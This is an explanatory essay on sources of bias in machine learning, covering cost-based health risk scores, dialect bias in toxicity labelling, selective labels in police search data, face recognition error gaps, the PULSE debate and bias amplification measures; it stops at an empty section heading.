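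Doctors had a say in who was enrolled, but they did little to correct the score's bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of the score, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates for each band, would have given 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, although this difference could easily be chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

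The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing only the label, from cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

However, Morse, the executive editor of Healthcare Finance News, reported that the software's developer, Optum, publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients. The enrolment figures at this hospital suggest that the other information did little to offset the score, though Optum may well be right about how health systems choose.

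People who agree on the facts still describe the fault differently. Obermeyer and colleagues call it algorithmic bias, and Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, blames "a flawed design choice". According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the decisive problem was a mismatch between the target and its proxy, rather than model bias in the conventional sense. The model added almost no algorithmic bias in the narrow sense, since it predicted its label about equally well for both races. The inequality was in access to care, and the designers brought it into the model by choosing cost as the label. They had ordinary reasons for the choice. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

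### Risk scores since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish their patients' records, but they released a synthetic dataset that imitates them, which other researchers have used to study the choice of label. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one simple model on cost and another on the number of chronic conditions, then converted both outputs into predicted conditions. Both models understated Black patients' illness relative to White patients', but the cost model did so by 0.47 conditions more. The health model left a gap of 0.13. The cost label also led the model to overstate women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the health label did not distort the comparison between the sexes.

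Modenesi and colleagues also found that the racial gap in the original commercial score, converted in the same way, had two parts. First, the score understated illness for everyone in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Second, within that group, it understated illness more for Black patients than for White patients. Correcting the score equally for everyone in the group would address only the first part. All these figures describe synthetic patients, so they are better evidence about how the label works than about the size of the gap in a hospital.

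Choosing a better label doesn't necessarily require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing candidate labels and tests it on the same three outcomes, using 1,024 records split equally between Black and White patients. The inputs may matter too, as they did when the applicants' group was hidden. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health-cost case to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a tool identifies.

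Medi-Cal, California's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, will use a different kind of label on a large scale. From January 1, 2027, its health plans must use a risk algorithm from the state's Department of Health Care Services to decide whom to contact first, according to the department's *About RSST*. Some of the algorithm's models predict bad outcomes such as hospital stays. Others predict who will fail to get recommended care, so a patient whose low spending would have made them look healthy can count as high-risk.

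DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) shows how a label of this kind can go wrong. Some Medi-Cal members also have Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people, which pays for most of their care. The state's records don't include those Medicare claims, so these members would have appeared untreated, and so DHCS left them out of the models that predict underuse.

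DHCS also checked whether recall (the true positive rate) in groups defined by race, language, sex and other characteristics was within 20% of the state average. The average for adults in the high-risk tier was 0.23, so the acceptable range was roughly 0.18 to 0.28. All but one of the adult groups and all but one of the children's groups met the standard. This is reassuring about the model's errors but is weaker evidence about its labels, because the check counts only needs that appear in the state's data. A person with an undiagnosed illness may be missing from both the labels and the test.

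Elsewhere, spending is still the standard label. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that payments to private Medicare plans depend on past spending patterns, which reflect underdiagnosis and poor access to doctors as well as need. Predicting cost makes more sense when the purpose is to pay for care. But if a formula sets lower payments for patients who have gone without care, plans have less money to treat them.

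### Annotators who misread a dialect

Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts. Researchers usually train these classifiers on posts labelled by paid online workers, who often see a post with no information about its author. In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company Alphabet, scored the first sentence 95% for toxicity and the second 6%.

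In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. One has about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other has about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

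The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the study's term for the vocabulary typical of White users. Yet it was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Both can be true if annotators had marked most of the African American English tweets as offensive, because a classifier that flags nearly all of them will then usually match the labels, even though it wrongly flags many of the few harmless ones. The second classifier also made the opposite mistake, more often with white-aligned English. It classed as harmless 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

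The pattern carried over to tweets outside the training collections. Both classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more than twice as often as those in white-aligned English. Among 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the classifiers flagged tweets by Black authors about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of racial bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, so it does not come from one careless labelling project.

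None of this proves that the labels were wrong. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, but say that testing this would take a deep understanding of how each community uses profanity. Their experiment on annotators examines the cause more directly. Separate groups of workers labeled the same 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each group. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race.

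When workers saw only the text of tweets in African American English, they said the tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and to 30.1% when they thought about the author's race. The words were the same each time, so the lack of context must account for some of the original labels.

The experiment doesn't show which answers were right. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have softened their judgements to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75% of the workers were White. A comparison with labels from people who speak the dialect would be more convincing. Annotators' beliefs influence their ratings too. Those who hold more racist beliefs tend to rate African American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic, and telling them the dialect of a tweet may not change that.

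### When annotators disagree

Unlike labels for heart attacks, labels for toxicity can differ between careful annotators without any of them having made a mistake. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.48. It fell to 0.30 when the question was whether the tweet offended the workers themselves. The wording of the question also affected the answers, since workers were much more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them.

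Builders often settle such disagreements by majority vote. This works well if the annotators make independent mistakes and are usually right. Suppose that each of five annotators has a 30% chance of misreading a harmless post as offensive. The majority will be wrong only 16% of the time. But if unfamiliarity with a dialect raises each annotator's chance of misreading a post to 60%, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time. Voting then makes the labels worse than those of a single annotator, and adding more annotators from the same pool makes them even worse.

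The vote also hides the problem, because if three annotators who didn't understand a post outvote two who did, the dataset records only "offensive". Training on the share of annotators who found the post offensive, here 60%, would keep some of the doubt, but that share would still depend on who was in the pool. Keeping each annotator's answer and some information about the annotator would at least let a later user check whether speakers of the dialect answered differently.

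### Language models as annotators

A team can also have a language model do the labelling, which is cheaper than paying five people per post. The model's judgements come from human text and preference data, so people still influence the labels indirectly. Using a model replaces the errors of a particular group of workers with those of one model, which may label many datasets.

Whether a language model labels posts more accurately than a group of annotators depends on how often each is wrong and whether their errors are independent. Suppose five annotators each misread 30% of 1,000 harmless posts, independently of one another. Their majority vote mislabels about 163 posts. A language model that misreads the same 30% every time mislabels 300, however many times it is asked. If it misread only 10%, it would mislabel 100, fewer than the five annotators. The model's consistency is not evidence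 for or against its accuracy, because it can repeat the same mistakes every time.

The errors are hardest to notice when one language model labels both the training data and the test data. A classifier can then score well by reproducing the labeller's errors, just as the hiring model could by copying its raters. To check for this, a team could write pairs of posts that mean the same thing in two dialects, like the two sentences that Perspective scored so differently, and see whether the label changes. Speakers of both dialects would need to confirm that the paired posts mean the same thing.

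## What does a model learn from a biased sample?

Even correct labels can mislead a model if the dataset covers some people badly. A group may hardly appear in it, as with the women in the heart-attack data. Or the dataset may include outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and police find out what is in a car only if they search it. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It also affects studies that compare judges with algorithms in bail cases, because a defendant in jail has little chance to reoffend.

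More data can cure the first fault but usually does nothing for the second.

### Too few examples

A model's estimates for a small group are noisier than its estimates for a large one. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain symptom have a disease, in each of two groups, and the dataset contains 9,500 such patients from one group and 500 from the other. About 95% of the time, the estimate for the large group will fall within 1 percentage point of the true rate, but the estimate for the small group may be off by as much as 4.

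The small group's share of the data matters as well as its number of examples. Suppose a model can learn one of two rules. The first gets 4% of the large group and 30% of the small group wrong, and the second gets 6% and 10% wrong. If the large group makes up 95% of the data, the first rule has an average error of 5.3% and the second 6.2%, so the model learns the first. The second rule has the lower average error only when the small group makes up more than about 9% of the data.

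Gathering ten times as many records in the same way would therefore reduce the noise but would not change which rule the model learns. Adding records from the small group alone, as the medical researcher did, helps with both problems. A more flexible model could learn a separate rule for each group, but it would still need enough examples from the small group.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes an extreme case in which a face recognition program's training data include only one Black person. The program would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and it would not learn the features that distinguish one Black person from another.

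### Gender Shades

In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph (*Gender Shades*, 2018). They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. These were easy pictures because the subjects faced the camera and held still. The table gives the share of each group that each program misclassified.

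| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of these portraits, compared with 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% of IJB-A, the two older test sets whose overall scores could hide such errors. The US government had designed IJB-A to be geographically diverse.

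The companies did not disclose their training data, so the audit could not establish that a shortage of examples caused the errors. Photo quality was another possible cause, because the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, since these were of good quality and covered a wide range of skin types. The programs still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men.

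Later results are better evidence about the cause. Microsoft quickly and greatly improved its results for Black women by balancing its datasets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up audit, which found that the companies named in Gender Shades had substantially narrowed their gaps. The same audit found similar disparities in an Amazon program, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

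### Face recognition since then

Face recognition is a different task, in which a system checks whether two photographs show the same person. The system can miss a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive). False positives can lead the police to pursue the wrong person. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to mistaken matches, and most of the people arrested were Black.

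The programs have become much more accurate, but they are still not equally accurate for everyone. In NIST's tests of matching under good conditions, the error rate fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top program in March 2025 produced false positives in roughly one comparison in 50 for West African women over 65 and one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a 358-fold difference. Among the ten best programs, the false positive rate for all West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans.

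Estimates of error rates for narrow groups are noisy, and the ratio of two such estimates is even noisier. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company puts the ratio between racial groups at about 1.5 in practice. Even a small ratio can matter when the police search with a blurred surveillance picture, because errors are then far more common for everyone.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives can differ between groups because some groups were under-represented in training. False negatives depend strongly on image quality. If a camera underexposes dark skin, better lighting would help more than additional training data.

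Error rates also appear to depend on where a program was developed. In 2019, NIST found up to 100 times as many false positives for people from some countries as for people from others, with high rates for East Asians. But a number of algorithms from China had low rates on East Asian faces, according to the NIST summary reproduced in Explore AI Ethics (2019). The most likely explanation is that developers train on the faces they can most easily collect.

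The gap also depends on how a user sets the program. British police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports that at the setting the police use, the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In limited circumstances, it is also more likely to return wrong matches for some groups. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that at a lower setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The government has since bought a replacement that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, so a gap of that size is evidently avoidable.

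### Balanced numbers and consent

Training a model on equal numbers of people from each group may not be enough to make it fair. One training set, BUPT-Balancedface, has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures, a difference that could affect a model. The Federation of American Scientists also cites experiments in which balanced data did not produce equal accuracy, and some in which less balanced data gave fairer results.

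*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a test set that helps to explain such results. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas, all of whom consented to this use. They reported most of their personal details themselves, whereas earlier researchers often had to guess people's race or gender from photos.

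Across eight tasks, models more often did worst on groups of people who were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry, but the pattern varied a good deal between models. One face detector did best on a group of women with Asian ancestry and worst on a group of men with African ancestry, while another did best on a group of women with African ancestry and worst on a group of European men.

Three well-known programs for matching faces were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her". Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variation in hairstyle, and suggested making programs robust to such changes instead of collecting more photographs of particular groups. If so, adding several photographs of the same woman with different hair could help, while adding one photograph each of thousands of women might achieve little.

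Different test sets can also give opposite results. Programs that find people in pictures were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE but for people with lighter skin on FACET, an earlier dataset. For one of these programs, the difference by skin tone was no longer statistically significant when Xiang and colleagues looked only at images that showed most of the body.

FHIBE is too small to test every subgroup reliably. It has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. If a program fails on 10% of a group's images, a test on nine independent images has a 39% chance of finding no failures.

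Collecting more images would be expensive. Xiang and colleagues paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, from which they chose the published set. They spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total comes to about $74 per published image, not counting the researchers' time. That expense gives builders who need millions of training images a reason to take them from the web.

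### What the web supplies and what filters remove

Images from the web come disproportionately from rich countries. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, was meant to cover natural images in general. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of its images came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A classifier trained on it was significantly worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from India and Pakistan. Bridegrooms there may dress quite differently from American ones, and the training data included few pictures of them.

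Newer datasets are not necessarily more balanced. Xiang and colleagues cite estimates that 89.1% of the images in COCO, another widely used collection, come from high-income economies and 3.0% from Africa. In FHIBE, 44.7% of the images come from Africa.

Builders can skew a collection further when they clean it. Many large face datasets begin with a program that searches web images for faces and discards the rest. As Buolamwini and Gebru point out, any systematic error in that program affects who ends up in the dataset. One detector that Xiang and colleagues tested had trouble with bald men, so a collection filtered with it would probably contain too few of them. The builders of IJB-A avoided detectors for this reason, but darker-skinned women were still rare in their dataset.

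Filters for web text can also reduce a dialect's share of the training data. Suppose a team removes toxic posts using the first of Sap and colleagues' classifiers, which wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. If the team starts with 5,000 inoffensive posts in the first dialect and 95,000 in the second, it will keep about 2,685 of the first and 86,450 of the second. The share of African American English falls from 5% to 3%, although every discarded post was harmless by the annotators' own labels. Collecting more posts wouldn't restore the balance, because the filter would discard the same proportions. Filters that favour polished prose could likewise remove more text by people who seldom write that way.

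### Searches of drivers

The police also act as a filter when they choose whom to search. Imagine 1,000 white and 1,000 Black drivers. In each group, 100 drivers look highly suspicious to the police, and 40% of them carry contraband. Another 400 look moderately suspicious, and 10% of them carry contraband. The other 500 don't look suspicious and carry none. Each group therefore has 40 + 40 = 80 carriers, a true rate of 8%.

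The police search only the highly suspicious white drivers, but both the highly and the moderately suspicious Black drivers. They record each driver's race and the result of any search, but not how suspicious the driver looked.

| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 100 | 500 |
| Searches that find contraband | 40 | 80 |
| Finds as a share of searches | 40% | 16% |
| Finds as a share of all drivers | 4% | 8% |
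| Searches as a share of all drivers | 10% | 50% |
| True share carrying contraband | 8% | 8% |

A model trained on the searched drivers gives white drivers a score of 40% and Black drivers a score of 16%. If the police then searched everyone who scored above 20%, they would search all the white drivers and none of the Black ones. The police were biased against Black drivers, but the model favours them. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal.

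Another team might train a model on all 2,000 drivers to predict who was "found with contraband", counting everyone the police didn't search as clean. This model would score white drivers at 4% and Black drivers at 8%, rating Black drivers as twice as risky. A model trained to predict the search itself would score white drivers at 10% and Black drivers at 50%. All three models learn from the same searches by the same police.

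Rambachan and Roth show that this result holds more generally. In their model, officers estimate the chance of finding contraband from everything they can see. They search a white driver if that chance is at least c and a Black driver if it is at least c − τ, where c is the cost of a search relative to the reward for finding contraband and τ is the strength of the bias. With c = 0.20 and τ = 0.15, the thresholds are 20% for white drivers and 5% for Black drivers, which produce the searches in the table.

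The first model learns the average outcome among searched drivers,

E[Y | X, R, S = 1],

where Y is whether the driver carries contraband, X stands for the recorded features, R for race, and S = 1 means that the police searched the driver. A larger τ lowers the threshold for Black drivers. The searches it adds are of people less likely to be carrying anything than those the police already searched, so the average can only fall or stay the same. At τ = 0.20 the police would search every Black driver, and the model's estimate would be 8%, which is correct. The estimate for white drivers stays at 40% whatever the value of τ.

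### "Bias in, bias out"

The slogan "bias in, bias out" is therefore true of only some models. It holds for the models that predict "searched" or "found with contraband", because the officers' bias affects those labels, but not for the model trained on the results of searches, where the bias affects only who gets into the sample.

Reversal doesn't make a model fair or accurate. The first model predicts twice the true risk for Black drivers and five times the true risk for white drivers. Its low score for Black drivers also depends on 360 fruitless searches of moderately suspicious people, while police didn't search similar white drivers. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether such a model is fair. They argue only that if it is unfair to Black drivers, a model trained on the searches of unbiased police would be even more unfair to them.

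Ten times as many records from the same police would still give 40% and 16%. Searching 500 drivers from each group at random would give about 8% for both, but police would have to search many people without grounds for suspicion. Officers could also record how suspicious each driver looked. The model would then estimate a 40% rate among highly suspicious drivers of both races, so the reversal would disappear for them. It would still have no results for moderately suspicious white drivers, because the police never searched any.

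### What the reversal needs

The reversal thus depends on officers acting on something that isn't in the data and accurately recording what they find. Suppose the police recorded only 10 of their 40 finds of contraband on white drivers. The white rate would drop to 10%, below the Black rate of 16%, and the model would again rate Black drivers as riskier. Such under-recording is label bias, which Rambachan and Roth exclude by assumption.

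The bias must also take the form of a different threshold. In hiring, this produces a reversal too. A manager who is prejudiced against Black applicants holds them to a higher threshold, so fewer get the job, but those who do perform better on average. A model trained on employees' performance then overrates Black applicants, and the more prejudiced the manager is, the more it overrates them. The model underrates a group that the manager favours, because its members met a lower threshold.

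Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that other kinds of discrimination may lead to different results. For example, a manager may be worse at judging one group. Suppose half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants would do the job well, and the manager hires 100 of each. If the manager can usually spot the good men but chooses among the women almost at random, perhaps 90 of the men hired and 50 of the women hired will succeed. A model trained on their performance will rate men far above women, even though the manager applied no harsher standard to women and the performance records are correct.

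Removing race from the data can also change the result. If nothing else in the records indicates a driver's race, the model trained on searches gives everyone a score of 20%, because 120 of the 600 searches produced a find. If other features reveal race completely, removing it makes no difference and the reversal remains. If they reveal it partially, the gap can move in either direction. Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race can reduce discrimination.

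They tested their argument on records of New York's "stop, question and frisk" programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons for a stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", as the information hidden from the model. Starting from real searches, they estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband, then pretended some of the searches had never happened. By changing the threshold for each race, they raised African Americans' share of searches from 80% to 95% while keeping the total number of searches the same.

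As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the models trained on "searched" and "found with contraband" placed more of them there. The theory holds up with realistic data and a standard statistical method, but the researchers added the bias themselves, in the form the theory assumes. Real officers may also misjudge people or selectively record what they find. They choose whom to stop as well as whom to search, and in some cities a model's own predictions influence where they patrol.

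## Can an algorithm add bias that its data do not contain?

In June 2020, a Twitter user gave a blurred photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University had built to turn low-resolution faces into detailed ones. It produced a sharp picture of a white man. According to VentureBeat, PULSE also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair. The pictures started a public argument among AI researchers about whether a system's bias always comes from its data.

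### The argument over PULSE

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE depended on a collection of mostly white faces, and LeCun predicted that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written Gender Shades and was then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, objected, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias". The Gradient collected their exchange and many of the replies.

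LeCun answered that he had never meant data were the only source of bias. He listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. But he said data had become the main one. Engineers used to design features by hand, which let them build in their assumptions, whereas a deep learning system learns its features from raw inputs such as pixels. He argued that choosing one kind of network over another would not make a system favour particular people.

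PULSE gives both sides some support. It searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that, when blurred, matches the blurred picture it was given, so it doesn't recover lost detail. A great many faces would match, and the search method partly determines which one comes out. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reports that the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama and the same StyleGAN model by starting the search from different random points. Suppose 80% of the faces that fit a blurred picture are light-skinned and the rest are dark-skinned. With the same data, a search that always returns the most likely kind of face will return a light-skinned one every time, while a random draw will return a dark-skinned one a fifth of the time.

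More balanced data did help, though. When PULSE's developers trained it on a more diverse dataset, its accuracy on race was between 79% and 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) compared PULSE with a method that samples from the images that fit the input, using a generator trained on a set of pictures that was half cats. Both methods appeared to pass the paper's three fairness tests, except that PULSE failed when the input was a single pixel. So LeCun was probably right about the main cause in this case, and the search method matters most when the input has very little information.

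His general claim is harder to defend. He recommended equalising how often each category appears during training, but someone replied that this is itself an algorithmic choice. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) contrasts two popular explanations, biased training data and biased programmers, and considers both likely to contribute. Neither explanation covers cases where the data are accurate and the programmers have no prejudice.

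### Accurate data, unequal results

Stinson uses alphabetical order as an example of an algorithm adding bias that its data do not contain. In American census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Handing out something scarce in alphabetical order, as the Toronto school boards did when they ran short of teachers, therefore leaves Asian and Pacific Islander people waiting more often. The children's surnames are accurate, so correcting the data would not remove this bias.

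The same rule can be harmless elsewhere. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall where about 80 students had surnames beginning with Z, and all but one of them were Asian. The sorting did not disadvantage them, because they had the same desks, lighting and paper as everyone else. Stinson uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, and a rule that is fair for one task can be unfair for another. People who insist that mathematics can't be biased are thinking of the rule apart from any task.

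Stinson describes a more elaborate rule, used to set Britain's school grades in 2020. The pandemic had cancelled the final exams, so the authorities used a model to adjust teachers' grades. The model relied heavily on each school's past results. If nobody at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not predict it for any pupil there, however good. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. The records were complete, and Stinson considers exam results arguably less biased than teachers' grades. The records did contain historical bias, since schools are unequal, but capping grades at a school's past best added a separate error for exceptional pupils at weak schools.

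Even artificial data can lead to unfair results. Stinson cites research on k-means, a standard method that divides points into k clusters and places a centre in each, so that the points are as close to the centres as possible overall. Suppose a health service wants to build two clinics along a road. Two towns of 500 people each lie at kilometres 0 and 10, and a village of 20 people lies at kilometre 30. If each town gets a clinic, the 20 villagers each travel 20 kilometres, for a total of 400. If one clinic is halfway between the towns and the other is in the village, the 1,000 townspeople each travel 5 kilometres, for a total of 5,000. A program that minimises the total distance will put the clinics in the towns, even though its address data are correct and nobody is prejudiced against the village.

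If the program instead minimises the average distance for whichever group is worse off, counting the towns as one group and the village as another, it will choose the second plan, because 5 kilometres is less than 20. That plan makes 1,000 people travel so that 20 don't have to, and many people would call it less fair than the first. We can calculate who is worse off under each objective, but someone still has to decide whether that outcome is acceptable.

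### Average accuracy and rare cases

Most training has the same structure as the clinic problem, with errors in place of kilometres. Reducing the average error can leave a small group with most of the mistakes. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker argues that builders can't solve this through data alone, because real data are messy and nobody can anticipate every feature that might cause bias, so they should also consider how their own choices affect groups with few examples. One such choice is how long to train. A model tends to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can save money but leave the model less accurate on rare cases.

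Compressing a trained model can also add bias. Engineers often delete most of a network's internal connections so that it will run on a phone, and its overall accuracy may hardly change. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker et al., 2020) found that accuracy fell much more on a few kinds of image than it did overall, and that compression could widen gaps by gender and age.

Privacy protection can also widen gaps between groups. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a trained model. In the usual method, each training example pulls on the model's settings, and the program reduces any pull above a fixed limit to that limit before adding random noise. Suppose 95 examples from a large group each pull with a strength of 0.8, and 5 examples from a small group, which the model still gets wrong, each pull with a strength of 4. The small group then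 supplies 20 of the total pull of 96, or 21%. With a limit of 1, it supplies 5 of 81, or 6%.

Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the method in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). In their experiment on recognising gender from photographs, accuracy fell much further for dark-skinned faces than for light-skinned ones. The method's designers had an admirable goal unrelated to race.

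In these experiments, the gap widened when the researchers kept the same data and changed only the method, so the method contributed to it. But the data were unbalanced in every experiment, so a defender of LeCun could still blame the sample, and the method might have widened the gap less if the sample had been balanced.

### Bias amplification

A model can also exaggerate a pattern in its training data. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that came to rely on grass to recognise dogs, and so labelled 85% of the animals on grass as dogs.

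Jieyu Zhao and colleagues proposed a measure of this in *Men Also Like Shopping*, published in 2017. They trained a model to describe who was doing what in photographs. For each activity, they calculated the share of pictures that showed each gender:

b(cooking, women) = c(cooking, women) / [c(cooking, women) + c(cooking, men)],

where c is the number of pictures. They did this once with the training labels and once with the model's predictions on new pictures. Amplification is the increase in the share of whichever gender was in the majority, averaged over all the activities. Women made up about 67% of the cooks in the training pictures and 84% of the cooks in the model's predictions, so the amplification for cooking was 0.17.

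A model can add bias by always making the most accurate guess. Suppose 67% of cooking pictures show women, whether or not the person's gender is clear. Gender is unclear in half the pictures, and the model gets the other half right. For the unclear half, the model will always guess "woman", because that is right 67% of the time. The predicted share of women will then rise to 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5%. Guessing at random in proportion to the training data would keep the share at 67%, but more of the guesses would be wrong.

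Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky found several faults in the measure and proposed a replacement in *Directional Bias Amplification* in 2021. The older measure ignores how common each group is overall. Suppose women appear in 30% of all pictures but 40% of cooking pictures. Cooking is then associated with women, but it counts as a male activity under the older measure because most of the cooks are men. If a model raises the predicted share of women in cooking pictures to 50%, bias falls by 0.10 on the older measure, although the association between women and cooking has become stronger.

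The older measure also mixes two kinds of error. A model might see a woman and wrongly predict that she is cooking, or see somebody cooking and wrongly predict that the person is a woman. Wang and Russakovsky measure these separately. For the effect of the group on the predicted task, they start with

Δ = P(T̂ = 1 | A = a) − P(T = 1 | A = a),

where A is the group, T is the true label for the task and T̂ is the model's prediction. They count Δ as it stands if the group and the task occur together more often than chance would produce, and reverse its sign if they occur together less often. Then they average over all the pairs.

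This is the direction that matters in hiring. Suppose the training labels mark 60% of men and 40% of women as suitable, and the model selects 70% of men and 30% of women. Then Δ is 0.10 for men and −0.10 for women. Reversing the sign for women and averaging the two values gives an amplification of 0.10. Wang and Russakovsky also recommend reporting a margin of error, because models trained in the same way can differ in how much they amplify bias.

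In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018), Klas Leino and colleagues showed that a common training method can amplify bias when data are scarce, by giving too much weight to many weakly informative features. If most of those features point towards the majority outcome, their errors add up, and the model predicts that outcome too often. More data would reduce this kind of amplification.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Arjun Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) defines amplification as a wider gap in errors between groups when one model is trained on everybody than when a separate model is trained on each group. The gap can be calculated exactly for ridge regression, a form of linear prediction that penalises large weights. The theory predicts that there may be a best penalty or training time for avoiding amplification, and that some gaps remain however large the model is. The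 mathematics covers only simple models, including a simplified kind of neural network, so the builders of a large commercial system could use it as a guide but would still have to test for amplification.

### An advertisement for science careers

An algorithm's objective can also produce a gap by interacting with a market. For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker tested a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for careers in science and technology. They set it to reach men and women alike, but over 20% more men than women saw it.

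Women who saw the advertisement were more likely to click on it than men were, so an algorithm that learned from clicks should have favoured them instead of treating them as less interested. Women's lower use of the site did not account for the gap either. The gap also did not follow the differences between countries in women's position in education and employment, which suggests that the algorithm had not picked up local prejudice about women's work.

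The remaining explanation was price. Platforms auction each opportunity to show an advertisement, and other advertisers pay more to reach women, especially younger ones. Suppose a careers advertiser bids the same amount for everybody, in equal numbers of auctions for men and women. If it wins 60% of the auctions for men and 50% of those for women, 20% more men than women will see the advertisement. Lambrecht and Tucker found a similar pattern on other large platforms. They could not inspect Facebook's code, so their explanation depends on the prices and on how well they excluded the alternatives. But it fits the higher click rate among women, which prejudice learned from users would not.

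Nobody in this account wanted to keep women out of science. A shop that bids more for women's attention may even value them more highly as customers. The careers advertisement lost more of the auctions for women, and the algorithm did not correct the imbalance because it was designed to get the most views for the money.

### Stereotypes about invented groups

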